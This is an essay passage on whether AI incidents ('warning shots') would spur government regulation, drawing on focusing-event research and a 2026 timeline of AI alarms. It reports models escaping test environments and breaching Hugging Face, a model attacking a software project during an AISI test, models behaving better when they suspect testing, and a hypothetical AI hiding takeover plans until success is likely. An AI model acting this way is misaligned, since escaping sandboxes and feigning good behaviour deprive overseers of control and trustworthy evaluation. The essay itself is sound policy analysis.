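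Even a small outbreak can get attention if people fear what it could become. DeLeo and colleagues compared outbreaks of new diseases with how often Congress discussed such diseases between 1995 and 2020. About eight extra human cases of bird flu worldwide in a three-month period were associated with roughly a third more entries on these diseases in the Congressional Record, presumably because members feared a pandemic.

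But attention to a disaster does not always lead to prevention. Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including one worth $2 trillion, and DeLeo and colleagues found that none aimed to prevent a similar crisis. This is a harsh test because the pandemic was still spreading, but the chance for reform usually passes once the public and the press lose interest. Voters also tend to reward relief more than preparation, which makes this pattern harder to change. A single event rarely brings reform by itself, and governments more often act after they have faced the same problem repeatedly.

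### How people could waste a warning

Writers on AI forums have raised doubts about warning shots. People who get their news from different sources may not agree on what happened. People may also blame a careless employee or a foreign government instead of the way companies build AI. They may get used to incidents that happen every few weeks, or demand a hasty measure that makes things worse.

Some evidence suggests that people can get used to disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six afterwards. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic. But hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in how many people they hit, so 18 are too few to show that the pandemic numbed people to disasters.

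A disaster can also use up the money for preventing the next one. *Defocusing Disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models this for climate change. A disaster makes prevention seem more worthwhile, but it also destroys wealth and forces the government to pay for rebuilding. Suppose a government has 100 to spend and puts 10% into prevention. After a disaster, it doubles that share to 20%, but rebuilding leaves only 40 to divide, so spending on prevention falls from 10 to 8. After a large AI-assisted attack on power stations, a government might similarly spend most of its money and effort on restoring electricity.

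People could also take a warning seriously but draw a dangerous lesson from it. When the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Americans were alarmed at how far their rival had come, and Congress funded science, education and a new space agency. A frightening demonstration of Chinese AI could likewise speed up the race to develop AI.

The best evidence for hope comes from an experiment on scandals. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports how people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States responded to news coverage of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. In all four countries, reading the coverage made people more supportive of regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to them. Anger explained part of the change, and people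 who came to care more about the issue were also more willing to take political action.

This suggests that an AI incident that can be blamed on a company could turn a vague wish for regulation into a stronger demand. But the real scandal did not lead Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law, although California and the European Union adopted tougher rules.

### The alarms of 2026

The events of 2026 are an early test, since several were alarming but none was a catastrophe:

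| Date | Alarming event | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws in software | On 7 April, the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs about it |
| 5 May | | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US officials test models before release |
| 21 May | | President Trump calls off the signing of an order on AI |
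| 2 June | | Trump issues a revised order that sets up voluntary reviews |
| 12 June | | The US bars foreigners from using two Anthropic models, then lifts the ban on 30 June |
| July | OpenAI models escape a test and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Alabama opens an investigation, reported in August |
| July | A model acts against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute publishes an analysis in October |
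| Early August | | The US completes its review framework but does not publish it |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
| September to December | AI-assisted hacking increases | Britain's cybersecurity agency reports the rise on 24 November, and the FBI issues a warning on 5 December |

The American government began moving toward AI oversight before there was a disaster. It had spent 2025 removing AI safety rules, but by May 2026 it was considering a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). People at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

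Officials acted in response to a threat to banks, infrastructure and national security. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, told Wall Street leaders to protect their systems. The meeting was slightly less dramatic than it sounds, because many of the bankers were already in town, as the White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that in May technology companies agreed to tests for cyber risks, misuse and threats to national security.

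This fits the idea that governments act when a danger reaches powerful people, but the timing doesn't prove it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists several causes of the change in policy, including rogue behaviour by AI models and a dispute over military contracts. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wanted to limit military uses of its AI. The same month, before the Mythos announcement, the head of an AI safety group told *The New York Times* that politics had shifted in the group's favour.

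Rivalry with China also held the government back. Trump abandoned the signing in May because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The order he issued 12 days later asks developers to show the government their most capable models 30 days before release. This is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

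Ten days after that, the government used a much stronger power. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, even those in the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman linked the government's closer oversight to fears that military intelligence in China or Russia could misuse advanced models.

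The government can therefore stop a frontier model within hours, without waiting for Congress. This is good evidence that concentrated power can act fast. It also shows why people worry about hasty measures, since a rule aimed at foreigners cut off every American user for a time. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now treat the voluntary reviews as compulsory. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

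The Center, a think tank critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president with this power could punish one company or favour another in secret. If the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker, it will learn little about AI risk from the episode.

### What governments learned from the July breach

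The Hugging Face breach looked more like loss of control than the Mythos announcement did. The AI carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Models from Meta and Anthropic were involved in similar incidents, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

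The breach was sudden, but the public learned about it slowly. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* suggests that public alarm was limited because OpenAI and others were still releasing details weeks later. Birkland's definition helps explain why the delay matters. If a company learns of a failure well before everyone else, it can prepare its own account of what went wrong, and journalists may have moved on by the time the worst details appear.

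The breach probably did little to bring about the framework that officials completed in August, because the June order had already called for one, but it may have affected the contents. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials were then considering whether to include models that anyone can download, though this could equally have been a response to hacking. The September accord is more closely connected to the breach, because it includes a promise to guard against unintended access. Members of Congress also introduced bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI.

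The British test caused even less political reaction. The AI Security Institute says that no harm resulted, and only one software project was affected. The autumn rise in hacking had many more victims. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com, and many of these cases are thought to involve AI. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks used familiar methods and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

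Following this advice will protect people, but it also lets governments respond without limiting AI development. Most official action in 2026 was about defending computers and keeping powerful models away from rivals. A country could do both well and still be unprepared for an AI system that its own developers could not control.

### Would extinction reach the powerful?

Some people expect leaders who understand the danger of AI to treat it as seriously as a possible war, because presidents and billionaires would die too if AI killed everyone. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this view. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, but the United States responded by building it, for fear that Germany would do so first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed getting rid of nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on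 how.

People rarely act on a danger they don't expect to happen, even if it threatens them too. A president who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand will worry more about the next election. Believing the risk is much higher isn't always enough to make people hold back either. Dario Amodei considers a civilisation-scale disaster far more likely than that, yet he runs one of the companies in the AI race. Money can be part of the reason, since the head of a successful AI company could become one of the richest people in history.

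Even someone with no interest in money might race to build AI because they trust themselves more than their competitors. Suppose five developers each think that their own AI would carry a 5% risk of extinction and anyone else's would carry 20%. Each then believes humanity would be safer if they won, so their fear of extinction gives them a reason to go faster, even though at most one of them can be right about the risks.

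Wealthy people may also hope to escape, as rich families did when they moved away from cholera. A remote house with its own food and power could help its owners survive a pandemic or a long blackout. It would be little use against an AI system that controlled the world's resources and had no reason to leave the owners alone. But if wealthy people wrongly believe a refuge would protect them, that belief can still weaken support for measures that would protect everyone.

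The smaller dangers of AI are more unevenly spread. A bank's chief executive has good reason to fear hacking but little reason to fear the automation of clerical work. This could make governments respond faster to hacking than to unemployment. But governments sometimes act when the victims have little power, as the EU did when it banned apps that make fake nude images.

### When the first disaster could be the last

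Cities usually built sewers after several epidemics, and smog killed people for years while others studied it and argued about remedies. Those failures left survivors who could do better next time. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently removed human control would leave nobody able to act on the lesson.

The usual reply is that smaller disasters will probably come first. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they are and how fast governments respond. Suppose AI has a 10% chance each year of causing a serious but recoverable disaster and a 2% chance of causing an irreversible one. The recoverable disaster would come first about five times out of six. If governments then took three years to bring in effective rules, there would be about a 6% chance of an irreversible disaster in the meantime. If the yearly risk doubled as AI improved, from 2% to 4% and then 8%, that chance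 would be about 13%. The numbers are invented to illustrate that a likely warning is much less useful when governments respond slowly.

Some dangers might give fewer warnings than others. An AI system capable of planning a takeover would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. The visible failures would then come mostly from weaker or clumsier systems, and fixing those failures might make people too confident about the other systems.

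The incidents of 2026 are mildly reassuring. AI models misbehaved openly while they were still too weak to do irreversible damage, which gave researchers real failures to study. When the AI Security Institute replayed its July test, newer Claude models attacked less often than the one in the original incident, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Training may have made the models safer, or they may behave better when they suspect they are being watched.
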